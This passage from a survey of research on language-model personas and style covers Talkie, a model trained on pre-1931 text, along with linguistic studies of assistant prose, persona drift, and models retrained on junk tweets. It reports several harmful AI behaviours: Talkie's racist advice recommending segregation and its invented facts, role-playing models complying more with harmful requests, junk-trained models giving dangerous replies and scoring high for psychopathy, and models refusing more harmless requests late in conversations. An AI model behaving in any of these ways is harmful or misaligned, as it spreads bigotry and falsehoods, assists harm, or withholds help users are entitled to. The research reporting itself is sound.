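Both versions would share some habits of the model that wrote them, which might hide a real difference between them. Some of the pairs should therefore be human-written. Many events already have such a pair, such as the newspaper reports of an earthquake and the later encyclopedia entry about it.

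## A chatbot built from etiquette manuals and encyclopedias printed before 1931

The models described so far learned mostly from the text of recent decades, so they shared much of their vocabulary and many opinions with their users. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a chatbot that has far less in common with its users. Talkie-1930, which its makers call a "vintage" language model, learned English from text printed before 1931 and learned from reference works such as etiquette manuals how to answer questions.

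### Old text and a modern twin

Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Its makers used only text published before 1931 because those works are out of copyright in the United States. All the text came from paper, and the software that converts scanned pages to text makes many mistakes. In the makers' experiments, a model that learned from raw conversions got only 30 per cent of the benefit of human transcriptions of the same texts. Automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent.

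They also trained a twin model, with the same architecture and amount of computation, on FineWeb, the filtered web collection that Myntti and colleagues used for comparison. The twin did better on standard tests, though removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models differ only in their training text, but that text differs in period, subject, register and number of scanning errors at once.

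*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely each model's predictions match the writing of the period. It uses 866 questions drawn from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, including diaries, letters and textbooks. A model gets a question right if it gives the genuine answer a higher probability than several others that are false or sound too modern. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right.

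| Model | Filling gaps in a text | Writing to a brief | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie before chat training | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie after chat training | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 |
| Modern twin, no chat training | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |

On the first two kinds of question, where the answers are long enough for style to matter, Talkie did about twice as well as its twin. Chat training hardly changed those scores, so Talkie kept most of its preference for period wording. But its accuracy on knowledge questions fell below the twin's.

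### Chat training without chat data

Levine and colleagues avoided ready-made instruction-tuning data because it would have brought in modern facts, style and expectations of how a chat assistant behaves. They built a substitute in three steps.

The makers began with old etiquette and letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias, and collections of poems and fables. The sources included *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859) and *Henley's Twentieth Century Formulas* (1914), a guide to practical recipes. The regular layout of these books makes it fairly easy to extract pairs of requests and answers. An entry headed "To freshen stale bread", for instance, could become a question about stale bread, with the instructions below it as the answer. The makers then fine-tuned the base model on these pairs in a simple chat format.

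In most of these books, an authority informs or instructs a stranger. The writer can't ask what the reader meant and has little reason to include a question they can't answer. A model that learns to converse from pairs drawn from these books gets few examples of hesitation or small talk.

The makers next trained Talkie to follow instructions better. They generated artificial prompts for summaries, information or the next turn of a conversation. Talkie wrote replies, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them. The makers used these judgements for online preference optimisation, in which the comparisons used fresh replies from Talkie as it changed. On prompts kept out of training, the judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five.

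Finally, a larger Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, held conversations with Talkie. The makers discarded the poorer conversations (a method called rejection sampling) and fine-tuned Talkie on the rest to remove remaining faults in how it conversed. Willison (2026), a software developer, pointed out that the chat version is therefore not purely historical, even if the base model is.

### A gentleman of uncertain date

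Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* reprints Talkie's advice to a gentleman visiting a lady. He "must not prolong his visit unnecessarily", and should call no more than "once a fortnight, in the winter, and once a month, in the summer". The full 119-word reply has eight modal verbs, such as "should" and "must", and no contractions, "I" or "you". This is the register of an etiquette manual, and it makes the speaker seem formal and sure of himself. But the reply answered a request for "the proper rules of etiquette", which would invite that register from many models.

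Willison asked Talkie to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a computer image format that didn't exist when its source books were printed. The reply began "An SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle was generated in 1860" and went on to claim that pelicans sometimes fish on horseback beside the Rhine. The impersonal grammar suits an encyclopedia. Talkie probably answered at all because its chat training paired every request with a reply, and reference books contain no examples of an author failing to understand a question.

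In the chat format, the model also has to supply a biography when a user asks for one. Its answer in the post *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?* describes an unmarried man born in Virginia in 1856, who was educated at Princeton, published several books and never used his legal training. Like the film-subtitle model's Julia, he is one of many possible speakers. The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested Talkie before its release, asked 70 separate copies about their profession, age and home for Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* Most were men, a surprising number lived in London, and their professions included physician, journalist and gentleman. Such people wrote for print, so this part of the character probably comes more from who published than from any one register.

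Breen also asked 100 copies what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. He argues that the base model contains knowledge of the 1920s, but that the manuals shifted the chat persona back towards the late Victorian era. Underwood and colleagues found evidence consistent with this when they had models write passages for particular dates, then used a classifier to estimate when each passage was written. On average, the base model's passages seemed 30 years too modern, and the chat version's 13. But the chat version may simply have been better at following the date in the prompt.

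Putting the modern twin through the same chat training would better test Breen's argument. If the twin also began to talk like a Victorian host, the manuals would be the cause; otherwise, most of the effect would have to come from the older pretraining text.

### Opinions in twelve words

Some of Talkie's character comes from what people of the period believed. Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, asked whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. Talkie refused, saying that "the association would be injurious to him", and recommended segregation. The answer is as composed as its advice on visiting, but the opinion would be racist in any register.

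In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) came close to separating opinion from manner. They had Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complete 12 sentences on moral questions, such as whether a married woman should take a job if her husband can support her. Each model gave a one-word verdict, then a reason of at most 12 words. Such short answers leave little room for register, yet the two models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 questions. Yakura and colleagues chose contested topics, so the models would presumably disagree less often on moral questions in general.

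Talkie's opinions also don't reliably match those of the public at the time. Eight of the questions came from old Gallup polls, the earliest from 1936, and Talkie agreed with the majority on five. Polay and colleagues argue that the printed record mostly contains the views of white, male and elite writers, and that a casual user may mistake these views for what everyone thought.

In the main experiment, Yakura and colleagues had 240 people talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgements. Before and after, the participants rated how much people a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest and good, on a scale from one to seven. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to Talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5. People apparently treated one chatbot's character as evidence about a whole society, which suggests that this risk is real.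 The participants knew which kind of model they had, and the models also differed in style and ability, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Yakura and colleagues suggest Talkie's modern twin as a better comparison.

The judge's preferences evidently did not remove these opinions. The judge rated how well Talkie followed instructions, and a bigoted answer can still follow an instruction. After the release, the makers added a separate model that hides flagged replies behind a button marked "Show it anyway".

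### How a judge passes on a style

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a modern model inevitably made Talkie's behaviour less true to its period. They report, for example, that an earlier version with 7 billion parameters came out of preference training "speaking in listicles", the numbered or bulleted articles common on the web.

For this to happen, the judge only had to prefer lists to paragraphs. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, then

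new odds of a list = old odds × (judge's odds)^(1/β).

The judge's odds are the number of times it prefers a list for each time it prefers a paragraph. The setting β controls how closely training keeps the model to its original behaviour, with lower values allowing more change. In an invented example, one reply in 50 is a list at first, and the judge prefers the list three times out of four. The old odds are 1 to 49 and the judge's odds are 3. With β at 0.5, the new odds are 9 to 49, so 16 per cent of replies are lists. With β at 0.2, they are 243 to 49, or 83 per cent, so a moderate preference can turn a rare form into the most common one.

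Old books contain many numbered rules and recipes, so the 7-billion-parameter version could have learned to write lists before a judge scored any of its replies. The judge would then have made lists more common by rewarding a style close to that of modern assistants. This is the most likely explanation, but the makers mention the lists only in passing and do not say how common they were. The artificial prompts may also have asked for lists.

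The same mechanism makes the rise from 2.0 to 3.4 hard to interpret. Claude supplied both the preferences and the ratings, so the score would have risen even if Talkie had only learned to write in ways Claude rates highly. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that Talkie improved. In that study, Talkie explained historical events and a Google model checked the answers. For events up to its cutoff, the share it explained correctly, with the right year, rose from 2.9 per cent before chat training to 34.5 per cent after it.

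Underwood and colleagues also tried to measure whether models sound like people or like language models. On their scale, writing that passes for genuine period prose would score about 100. Talkie scored 32.6 before chat training and 32.1 after it. The judge can't have caused the low score, because the base model was not trained with it. Underwood and colleagues advise against giving this measure much weight, and its classifier was trained to spot imitations partly on Talkie's own output.

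Levine and colleagues hope to use vintage base models as the judges. Luo and colleagues took another approach with TypewriterLM, a 7.2-billion-parameter model with a 1913 cutoff. Every word in its training answers had to come from the historical passage the answer drew on, except for a few function words such as "the". This keeps out modern vocabulary, but a modern model still helped select the examples, and an answer formatted as a list would pass the rule if all its words were old.

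### Leaks and other historical models

Some later text also got into Talkie's pretraining data. Its makers filtered out documents containing anachronistic phrases, but the model still has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The amount of later text seems small. When Luo and colleagues asked the chat version about 1,025 events from after 1930, its answers showed knowledge of 0.9 per cent of them by a lenient standard, and none of those answers also gave the right year. So little modern text is unlikely to have shaped the persona much, although a test of facts would not detect modern attitudes.

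Most other historical models are smaller. Mr. Chatterbox, with 340 million parameters, was trained on Victorian books, and GPT-1900, with 3.3 billion, on text written before 1900. Ranke-4B is a family of models with training cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Tests of these models have mainly covered knowledge and language, so there is little evidence on whether the models' characters resemble Talkie's. However, *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a model trained on classical Chinese reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank.

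Luo and colleagues tested how an old-fashioned style affects performance. They took everyday questions from HellaSwag, which tests models on how a passage continues, and had a modern model rewrite some of them in 1800s prose. The rewriting lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, from 66 to 54 per cent and raised TypewriterLM's from 36 to 40 per cent. Talkie's barely changed. A model can therefore look less capable just because a test is in an unfamiliar style.

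A modern model can also imitate the past on request. In the tests by Underwood and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra missed the requested date by an average of four years, compared with 13 for Talkie. But the strongest modern models tended towards caricature, with too many "thees" and "thous" and improbably pious women.

Modern models prompted with old text may revert to modern usage. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) compares small models trained on Polish text from before 1919 with two modern Polish models. When the prompt used the old spelling "-cya" for a common word ending, the modern models still wrote the current "-cja" in 45 and 77 per cent of cases. The largest historical model did so in 3 per cent.

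## The written style that assistant training produces

Talkie learned to answer questions from etiquette manuals and encyclopedias. Ordinary assistants learn from requests and answers that people or other models wrote for the purpose, and then from raters' preferences. Many users recognise the resulting prose even if they can't say what distinguishes it. Linguists have described it using Biber's features, and some have compared base models with tuned versions to see which stage of training produces it.

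### Participles and abstract nouns

In *Do LLMs Write Like Humans?* (2025), Alex Reinhart and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave six models 500-word extracts from human texts and had them write the next 500 words. Two of the models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other four were base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3. The researchers counted how often 66 of Biber's linguistic features appeared. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), the instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did, and nominalisations 1.5 to 2 times as often.

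A present participial clause uses an "-ing" verb to add a second statement to a sentence, as in "Bread stales quickly in the cold, making the freezer a better choice." A nominalisation turns a verb or an adjective into an abstract noun, so that "if you refrigerate bread" becomes "the refrigeration of bread", which leaves out the person doing it. Neither is unusual in itself, but a classifier that used these features could identify the writer of a text, either a person or one of the six models, 66 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for guessing.

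In Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human or Is It AI*, Reinhart says that people change how they write to suit the situation, while models such as ChatGPT and Llama have a way of writing that they don't necessarily change.

In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared human and model writing in two registers. They collected 50 student essays and 50 Wikipedia entries, then asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, for an essay or an entry on each of the same topics. The human essays and entries differed clearly in how often they used common words such as "that", "not" and "the". When the prompt asked for 1,000 words, the model's essays and entries were indistinguishable on the main dimension of this variation. With a simpler prompt they differed, but less than the human texts did. With both prompts, the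 model's essays were closer to human encyclopedia entries than to human essays.

The assistant's register therefore resembles an encyclopedia's, but not exactly. GPT-3.5 used more nominalisations than the human writers and fewer passive verbs, although passives are common in formal prose. Its 50 most frequent words included 18 content words, such as "ethical", "impact" and "challenges", compared with two in the human texts. Dentella and colleagues found a dimension that separated the model from people in both registers, with nominalisations and phrases joined by "and" at one end and adverbs and passives at the other. They consider this combination unusual, but three of the four features also belong to Biber's third dimension, which has nominalisations and joined phrases at its explicit end and adverbs at the other.

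That study used one model from 2023, but newer models show the same tendency even when they only edit. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared how students and models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, using an expert's comments on each. When the students revised their own essays, the frequency of each word class typically changed by less than 5 per cent. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and increased adjectives by 57 to 90 per cent. Even when the prompt asked for minimal edits, they removed 31 to 56 per cent of the pronouns. One student had written "we are always looking for the 'next thing'". Gemini, asked to expand the essay, changed this to "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement", replacing the pronoun and verb with an abstract noun.

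### Before and after tuning

In Reinhart's study, the base versions of Llama stayed closer to human writing than the instruction-tuned ones. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, made a similar comparison with 16 models in English and Czech. They gave each model the first 500 words of texts from a varied collection of British English and compared its continuations with the authors' own. The base models received only the extract, while the tuned models were also told to continue in the same manner and style, because they tended to treat the extract as a problem to solve, for example by summarising or rating it.

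People don't keep exactly the same style throughout a text either. In this collection, the second parts scored 1.5 points lower on average on Biber's first dimension, which means they were slightly more informational. The benchmark allows for such changes by measuring the model's departure against the variation between the two human parts. For each dimension d,

b(d) = average of (human second part − model's continuation) / standard error of (human second part − human first part).

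The overall score for English is √(b(1)² + b(2)² + … + b(6)²), so a model scores low only if it is close to the human texts on all six dimensions. The scores are easy to misread because they are measured in standard errors, which shrink as the number of texts grows. With 400 texts, a standard error would be a twentieth of the standard deviation, so a score of 40 on one dimension would mean a shift of two standard deviations, not 40 times the usual change within a human text.

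Most of the models shifted the English texts in the same directions. Their continuations were more informational than the originals, less abstract on the fifth dimension, and more explicit on the third, where many of the shifts were very large. This agrees with the excess of nominalisations that Reinhart found. The models reproduced the narrative dimension fairly well.

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B had the best overall score. Its continuations differed from the human ones about as much as the two parts of a human text differ from each other. Davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, did very well on the third dimension, where most other models failed, but shifted significantly on three other dimensions. Milička and colleagues consider davinci-002 an especially useful comparison because developers may have trained more recent base models on text from earlier assistants. If they did, those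 models already have some of the assistant style before tuning.

The tuned Llama failed completely on some texts, which all scored about −30 on the first dimension, further towards the informational end than the average official document. OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 both as a chat model and in a mode that continues text, so the two could also be compared. The second mode is not a true base model, because it also had preference training. Chat tuning barely changed the scores of news and academic writing, which were already informational, but it changed those of fiction a lot. If this holds for other models, assistant training affects a model's voice most in the registers furthest from reference prose.

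Some of the style comes from the prompt. Milička and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 with the long instructions that OpenAI used in ChatGPT, which begin by identifying the model as ChatGPT. Although the weights were unchanged, the model's style was then closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to that of GPT-3.5 with the short instruction.

The advantage of base models applies only to English, because Milička and colleagues found no base model that worked properly in Czech. They tried davinci-002 and Llama, but neither produced usable Czech text. The best model in Czech, Claude 3 Opus, scored nearly 40 overall, and even the worst models in English scored only slightly higher. The Czech and English scores are based on different sets of dimensions, so they are only roughly comparable.

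These studies also don't show which part of assistant training matters most, because the tuned models had usually gone through both instruction tuning and preference optimisation. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Robert Kirk and colleagues that compared the two stages directly. Preference optimisation made the models' output significantly less varied than instruction tuning alone did, but Kirk and colleagues measured variety in wording and meaning, not Biber's features.

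### Distance from human writing in five registers

A model that continues a human text can copy the register of the 500 words it is given. Nieth and colleagues instead used prompts that described the situation, such as who was talking and about what, but included none of the human text. Seven instruction-tuned open models wrote conversations, introductions to academic papers, how-to articles, short stories and news reports. The researchers limited both human and machine texts to about 400 tokens and compared 600 of each for every register.

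To compare two collections of texts, they used maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Each text becomes a list of 67 feature rates, which places it at a point in a space with 67 dimensions. A function called a kernel then gives each pair of texts a similarity between 0 and 1:

k(x, y) = exp(−(distance between x and y)² / (2σ²)).

The setting σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the researchers based it on the median distance between human texts. If h stands for a human text and m for a model's text, then

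MMD² = average k(h, h′) + average k(m, m′) − 2 × average k(h, m).

The first two terms measure how similar the texts within each collection are to one another, and the last measures how similar the two collections are. If both came from the same distribution, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero.

MMD can detect differences that a comparison of averages would miss. Suppose half of a group of human texts score −1 on a single feature and half score 1, while a model's texts all score 0. Both groups average 0, but the model's texts don't vary. With σ set to 1, the average similarity is 0.57 among the human texts, 1 among the model's texts, and 0.61 between the two groups. MMD² is then 0.57 + 1 − 1.21, or about 0.35.

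The MMD² between two samples of human texts rarely exceeded about 0.0025. Every model's texts were further than this from the human texts in every register. The Qwen models came closest in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus 70B came closest in academic papers and how-to articles. Larger models were not consistently closer.

Conversation was much harder for the models to match than how-to articles, and all seven wrote it in a less involved style than people use. The task, though, was to write a transcript of people talking, which is not what an assistant does when it answers a user. The human transcripts record what people said in real time, with no chance to tidy it up. When Nieth and colleagues varied the order, tone and formality of the conversation prompts, the ranking of the models stayed the same.

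Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little. The main exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which came much closer to human-written stories and news with examples. In conversation, it did better with one example than with two or three. No model reached the human range in any register.

Every model again used participial clauses and nominalisations more often than human writers did in every register, except in the Qwen models' stories. All the models also used longer words. Some habits appeared in only one register, such as a high rate of split infinitives in academic papers. Since Nieth and colleagues tested no base models, they could not tell whether tuning had caused any of these differences.

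The assistant's style stands out less in writing that is already formal. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) used linguistic features to separate human scientific prose from prose that language models had written or revised. Given one text of each kind, its statistical model would correctly identify the machine text about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The machine texts had denser vocabulary and more complex syntax, but the features explained only a small part of the difference.

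### A narrower range

Gude and colleagues studied variety within a single register. They compared the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles with versions by six base models from 2023 and six tuned models from 2024. A detailed computer grammar of English identified the constructions in each sentence. One of their measures of variety was the Shannon index, which ecologists use for the diversity of species:

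H = −Σ p(i) × ln p(i),

where p(i) is the share of construction i. Two constructions used equally often give an index of 0.69, while a 90 to 10 split gives 0.33.

The journalists used the most varied grammar, followed by the base models and then the tuned models. The base models used a wider variety of word types, classified by grammatical behaviour, than the journalists did, but the tuned models did not. The change after tuning is clearer in sentence structure.

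| Writer | Average sentence length in tokens | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 22 | 32–33% | 12–13% |
| Base models | 18–19 | 35–39% | 10–13% |
| Tuned models | 26–30 | 1–4% | 2% |

The tuned models wrote almost no short sentences. They used more adjectives and common nouns than the base models, and fewer personal pronouns. GPT-4o included very few quotations, though quotations are routine in news. Gude and colleagues suspect that training against false statements taught it to avoid quotations, since a model given only a headline would have to invent them.

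The comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning, because the two groups of models also differ in age, size, training data and prompts. The base models continued from a headline and three words, while the tuned models received instructions to write a paragraph of two or three sentences, which could discourage fragments on their own.

Other evidence is consistent with this but doesn't establish the cause. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that models used a smaller vocabulary than people and repeated phrases more often. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues studied more than 880,000 texts and found that language models are also making people's writing more alike, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

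### Divergence in base models

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) compared 13 models with large collections of training text and found that base models also diverged strongly from that text. He concluded that instruction tuning and preference training do not cause the familiar AI style or make it worse, which seems to contradict the studies by Reinhart and Milička.

He used simple text searches to count 24 markers, including headers, bullet points, semicolons and stock phrases such as "delve into" and "in conclusion". Each model wrote 1,000 texts in response to 15 prompts, such as a request for a detailed analysis of remote work. He then divided each marker's frequency in the model's texts by its frequency in the training text, so a ratio of 1 means the marker was equally common in both. The table gives the average ratio for the four models he tested both before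 and after tuning.

| Model | Base | Tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The average more than doubled with tuning in three of the four pairs. None of the changes is statistically significant, but a real difference would be hard to detect because the averages depend heavily on a few rare markers. If the average covers all 24 markers, headers account for more than four fifths of the tuned OLMo's 104.6. In the base Llama 3.1, the only base model that scored higher than its tuned version, "delve into" accounts for about 60 per cent of the average.

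The choice of baseline also has a large effect on these ratios. The tuned OLMo used headers about 2,100 times as often as Dolma, the collection that Mahapatra used as the reference for OLMo models. Headers are about 800 times as common in the Pile, his reference for most of the other models, as in Dolma, so the same output would have had a ratio of about 2.6 against the Pile. Semicolons are six times as common in the Pile as in Dolma, probably because programmers end lines of code with them. The models' semicolon ratios may therefore be low mainly because the models were writing essays rather than code.

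A person who answered the same 15 prompts would also diverge from the Pile, which contains court opinions, code and emails as well as essays. Mahapatra himself attributes the divergence partly to register, arguing that training text mixes many kinds of document while the prompts call only for formal exposition. He adds that some features tend to recur once they appear. For example, a text with one header is likely to have another.

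The baselines and prompts therefore explain most of the disagreement. Reinhart and Milička gave models a human text and measured how well the models kept to its register. Mahapatra asked for exposition and measured how far the result was from a mixture of all kinds of text. A base model can do well on the first test and badly on the second. The choice of features matters too, because a model could learn to insert headers without changing its grammar. A better test of tuning would be to give the base and tuned versions of a model the same essay questions and compare their answers with human essays.

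### What readers make of the style

Some of an assistant's apparent character follows fairly directly from these features. Long words and abstract nouns are typical of formal writing, so readers will probably think the writer is formal. A text with few pronouns refers less to the writer and reader, which may make it seem detached. Nagao and colleagues found that a rational manner made a chat partner seem more conscientious and less extraverted to an automatic judge. The assistant's usual register could have a similar effect.

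Helpfulness, by contrast, depends mostly on what the answer contains. For example, a participial clause can introduce a warning about mouldy bread whether the warning is useful or wrong. Headers and lists might make an answer look helpful because they make it easier to scan, but none of these studies tested that.

When the three models in Abdulhai's study edited the essays on self-driving cars, they made the prose less personal but more emotional. The share of positive words rose by 37 to 54 per cent and the share of negative words by 24 to 38 per cent. Prose can change in both ways because a word list counts "promising" and "dangerous" as emotional whether or not the text mentions anyone who hopes or fears.

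In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, words of more than seven letters made up 25.6 per cent of the models' political messages and 21.5 per cent of those written by people. The models' messages also had a higher reading level, though their sentences were not longer. They were about as persuasive as the human ones. Readers who found the models' messages persuasive tended to see the author as factual, logical and dispassionate, whereas the human messages persuaded more when the author seemed original. One would expect the models' register to give that impression, but the models may also have used more facts and arguments, so the grammar may not be the cause.

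Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Those who let the model write much of the essay rated the result as much less in their own voice and somewhat less creative than people without access did, but were just as satisfied with it. Their essays had half as many pronouns, and the share that took no side was 69 per cent higher.

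This last difference is about content, although a reader might well attribute it to a cautious or detached character. It is also uncertain how much of the difference the model caused, because the researchers assigned access at random but participants chose how heavily to use the model. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them.

The edited essays on self-driving cars avoid this problem and also show that a change of style can bring a change of opinion. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed this to say that the country was not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". By contrast, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that meaning mostly survived when three models polished Reddit posts and scientific papers.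 On an automatic measure, 87 per cent of the similarity scores were above 0.95. Such measures can miss a reversed conclusion, because two texts that disagree about a subject still share most of their content.

### Back to the default voice

A user can ask an assistant for a different voice, but the assistant may not keep it up. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) told seven instruction-tuned models to play eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, the manager in *The Office*. Each conversation lasted more than 100 rounds. In some, the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes. In others, the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan.

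The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points, from beginning to end, and asked the model the same test questions at each point. Any change in the answers therefore came from the preceding conversation. A second language model scored most of the results, and its ratings agreed substantially with one researcher's ratings of 250 examples.

As the conversations went on, the models' replies became less faithful to the character's background and manner of speaking, and more often revealed that a language model was writing. This happened faster when the user made ordinary requests. On a Big Five interview, the models moved away from their characters' traits and towards those they showed without a persona. By the end, a program that searched for words typical of either the character or the default assistant found 41 per cent fewer matches than at the start.

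At first, models playing a character were more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models without one. They refused more as the conversation continued, until they behaved much like the default assistant. Style, trait scores and behaviour all moved in the same direction here, as one would expect if the whole persona was weakening and not just its vocabulary, though they need not always move together. In the interviews, the models also came to refuse more harmless requests.

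Luz de Araujo and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation, that the models had lost the description of the character, because every conversation fitted within the amount of text the model could process. They suggest that the description's influence is diluted as the conversation grows. Register may add to this effect. A recipe calls for instructions whoever is supposed to be writing it, and the assistant's default voice is well suited to instructions. Once the conversation contains a few replies in that voice, the most predictable next reply is another like them. Larger models kept their characters better but still partly lost them by the end.

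## Further training on short, popular tweets

Unlike a prompt, further training changes a model's weights, so its effects can outlast any conversation. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) resumed the next-token training of four finished assistants on Twitter posts. "Brain rot" is a popular name for the mental decline people blame on too much trivial online content, and the researchers proposed that junk text causes a lasting decline in language models too. After training on short, popular tweets, the models on average reasoned worse and gave more dangerous replies to harmful requests. One of them, Llama 3 8B, also scored far higher for psychopathy.

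### Two definitions of junk

Xing and colleagues started with a million public tweets from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways. Their popularity definition counts a tweet's likes, retweets, replies and quotes. Junk tweets have a total above 500 and fewer than 30 tokens, while control tweets have a total of zero and more than 100 tokens. Only about 3 per cent of the tweets had totals above 500, and about 1 per cent were longer than 100 tokens. Each set came to about 1.22 million tokens, which was all the control text available, so the junk set must contain at least 40,000 tweets and the control set at most about 12,000.

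Under the quality definition, which does not depend on popularity, GPT-4o mini labelled each tweet junk or high quality. Its instructions listed signs of junk, including conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam and posts that flaunt exotic holidays or perfect relationships. They also listed extreme brevity, so the two definitions overlap. Three researchers labelled a sample using the same instructions, and their agreed labels matched the model's in 76 per cent of cases, compared with about half expected from guessing.

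Neither definition identifies a register in the linguist's sense. Short, popular tweets probably share some grammar because people write them for the same medium and audience, but they can be jokes, announcements or news. Xing and colleagues compared the variety of vocabulary, which was almost the same in the junk and control sets, but did not count grammatical features.

The four models were Llama 3 8B and three Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, already tuned to follow instructions. For each definition, the researchers mixed junk and control tweets into training sets that were 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent junk. Each model made three passes through its set. Because the tweets damaged the models' ability to follow instructions, the researchers then tuned every model again on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of requests with machine-written answers. They tuned the original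 models the same way before testing them, so the Alpaca examples alone cannot explain the differences between the retrained and original models.

### Answers without reasoning

One test used school science questions and told the model to think step by step. Llama answered 77.2 per cent correctly before it saw any tweets, 72.1 per cent after the control tweets and 57.2 per cent after the popular junk tweets. Without the instruction to reason, the scores were 47.5, 46.2 and 41.6 per cent. The gap between junk and control was about three times as large when the model was told to reason step by step, so much of the loss seems to come from the reasoning it wrote before answering.

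GPT-4o mini sorted the junk model's 501 wrong answers by type of failure. In 74.8 per cent of them, the model had answered without any reasoning. It may have picked up this habit from tweets, which seldom include reasoning. Length is only part of the explanation, because a version of Llama trained on short tweets of any popularity made 402 errors and left out the reasoning in 29.8 per cent of them.

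Xing and colleagues also tested popularity and length separately. Popular tweets lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points compared with unpopular ones, and short tweets lowered it by 10 points compared with long ones. Length had the larger effect on how the models handled harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of their replies to AdvBench, a list of dangerous instructions, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale on which 100 is the worst. Short tweets raised this risk score by 28.6 points compared with long ones, while popular tweets raised it by only 6.4 compared with unpopular ones. Xing and colleagues leave open why popularity matters. The models presumably read only the tweets, not the number of likes, so the cause must be something in the wording or subjects of popular tweets.

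The researchers then tried to repair the junk-trained Llama. When they asked it to criticise and revise its own answers, it made more errors. Criticism from GPT-4o mini worked better, and after six rounds the model skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original. More training helped only partly. Increasing instruction tuning from 5,000 to 50,000 Alpaca examples narrowed the gap to the original model from 27.4 to 17.4 points on harmful requests, but only from 20.0 to 17.3 on reasoning. Training on control tweets helped less than instruction tuning.

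Xing and colleagues conclude that the model had deeply internalised the damage. That may be too strong, because 50,000 examples is very few compared with the more than 10 million that Meta originally used to tune Llama 3. Training on control tweets was also unlikely to repair the damage, since it had made the original model slightly worse.

### What the control tweets did

The researchers measured personality with TRAIT, a test that turns questionnaire statements into everyday situations and has the model choose a response. It covers the Big Five and three "dark" traits: narcissism (self-importance), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy (callousness and lack of remorse). Scores run from 0 to 100. Xing and colleagues prefer TRAIT to self-description because it requires decisions in concrete situations, but the model still only picks from a list, so some of the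 usual weaknesses of questionnaires remain.

Dark-trait scores can also depend on the setting. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026), most models scored lower on narcissism and Machiavellianism in job or legal scenarios where looking good would be an advantage.

The table shows Llama's results under the popularity definition.

| Measure | No tweets | 0% junk (control) | 20% junk | 50% junk | 80% junk | 100% junk |
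|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 47.0 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 23.0 | 31.0 | 35.4 | 33.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 66.8 | 64.3 |
| Risk on harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |

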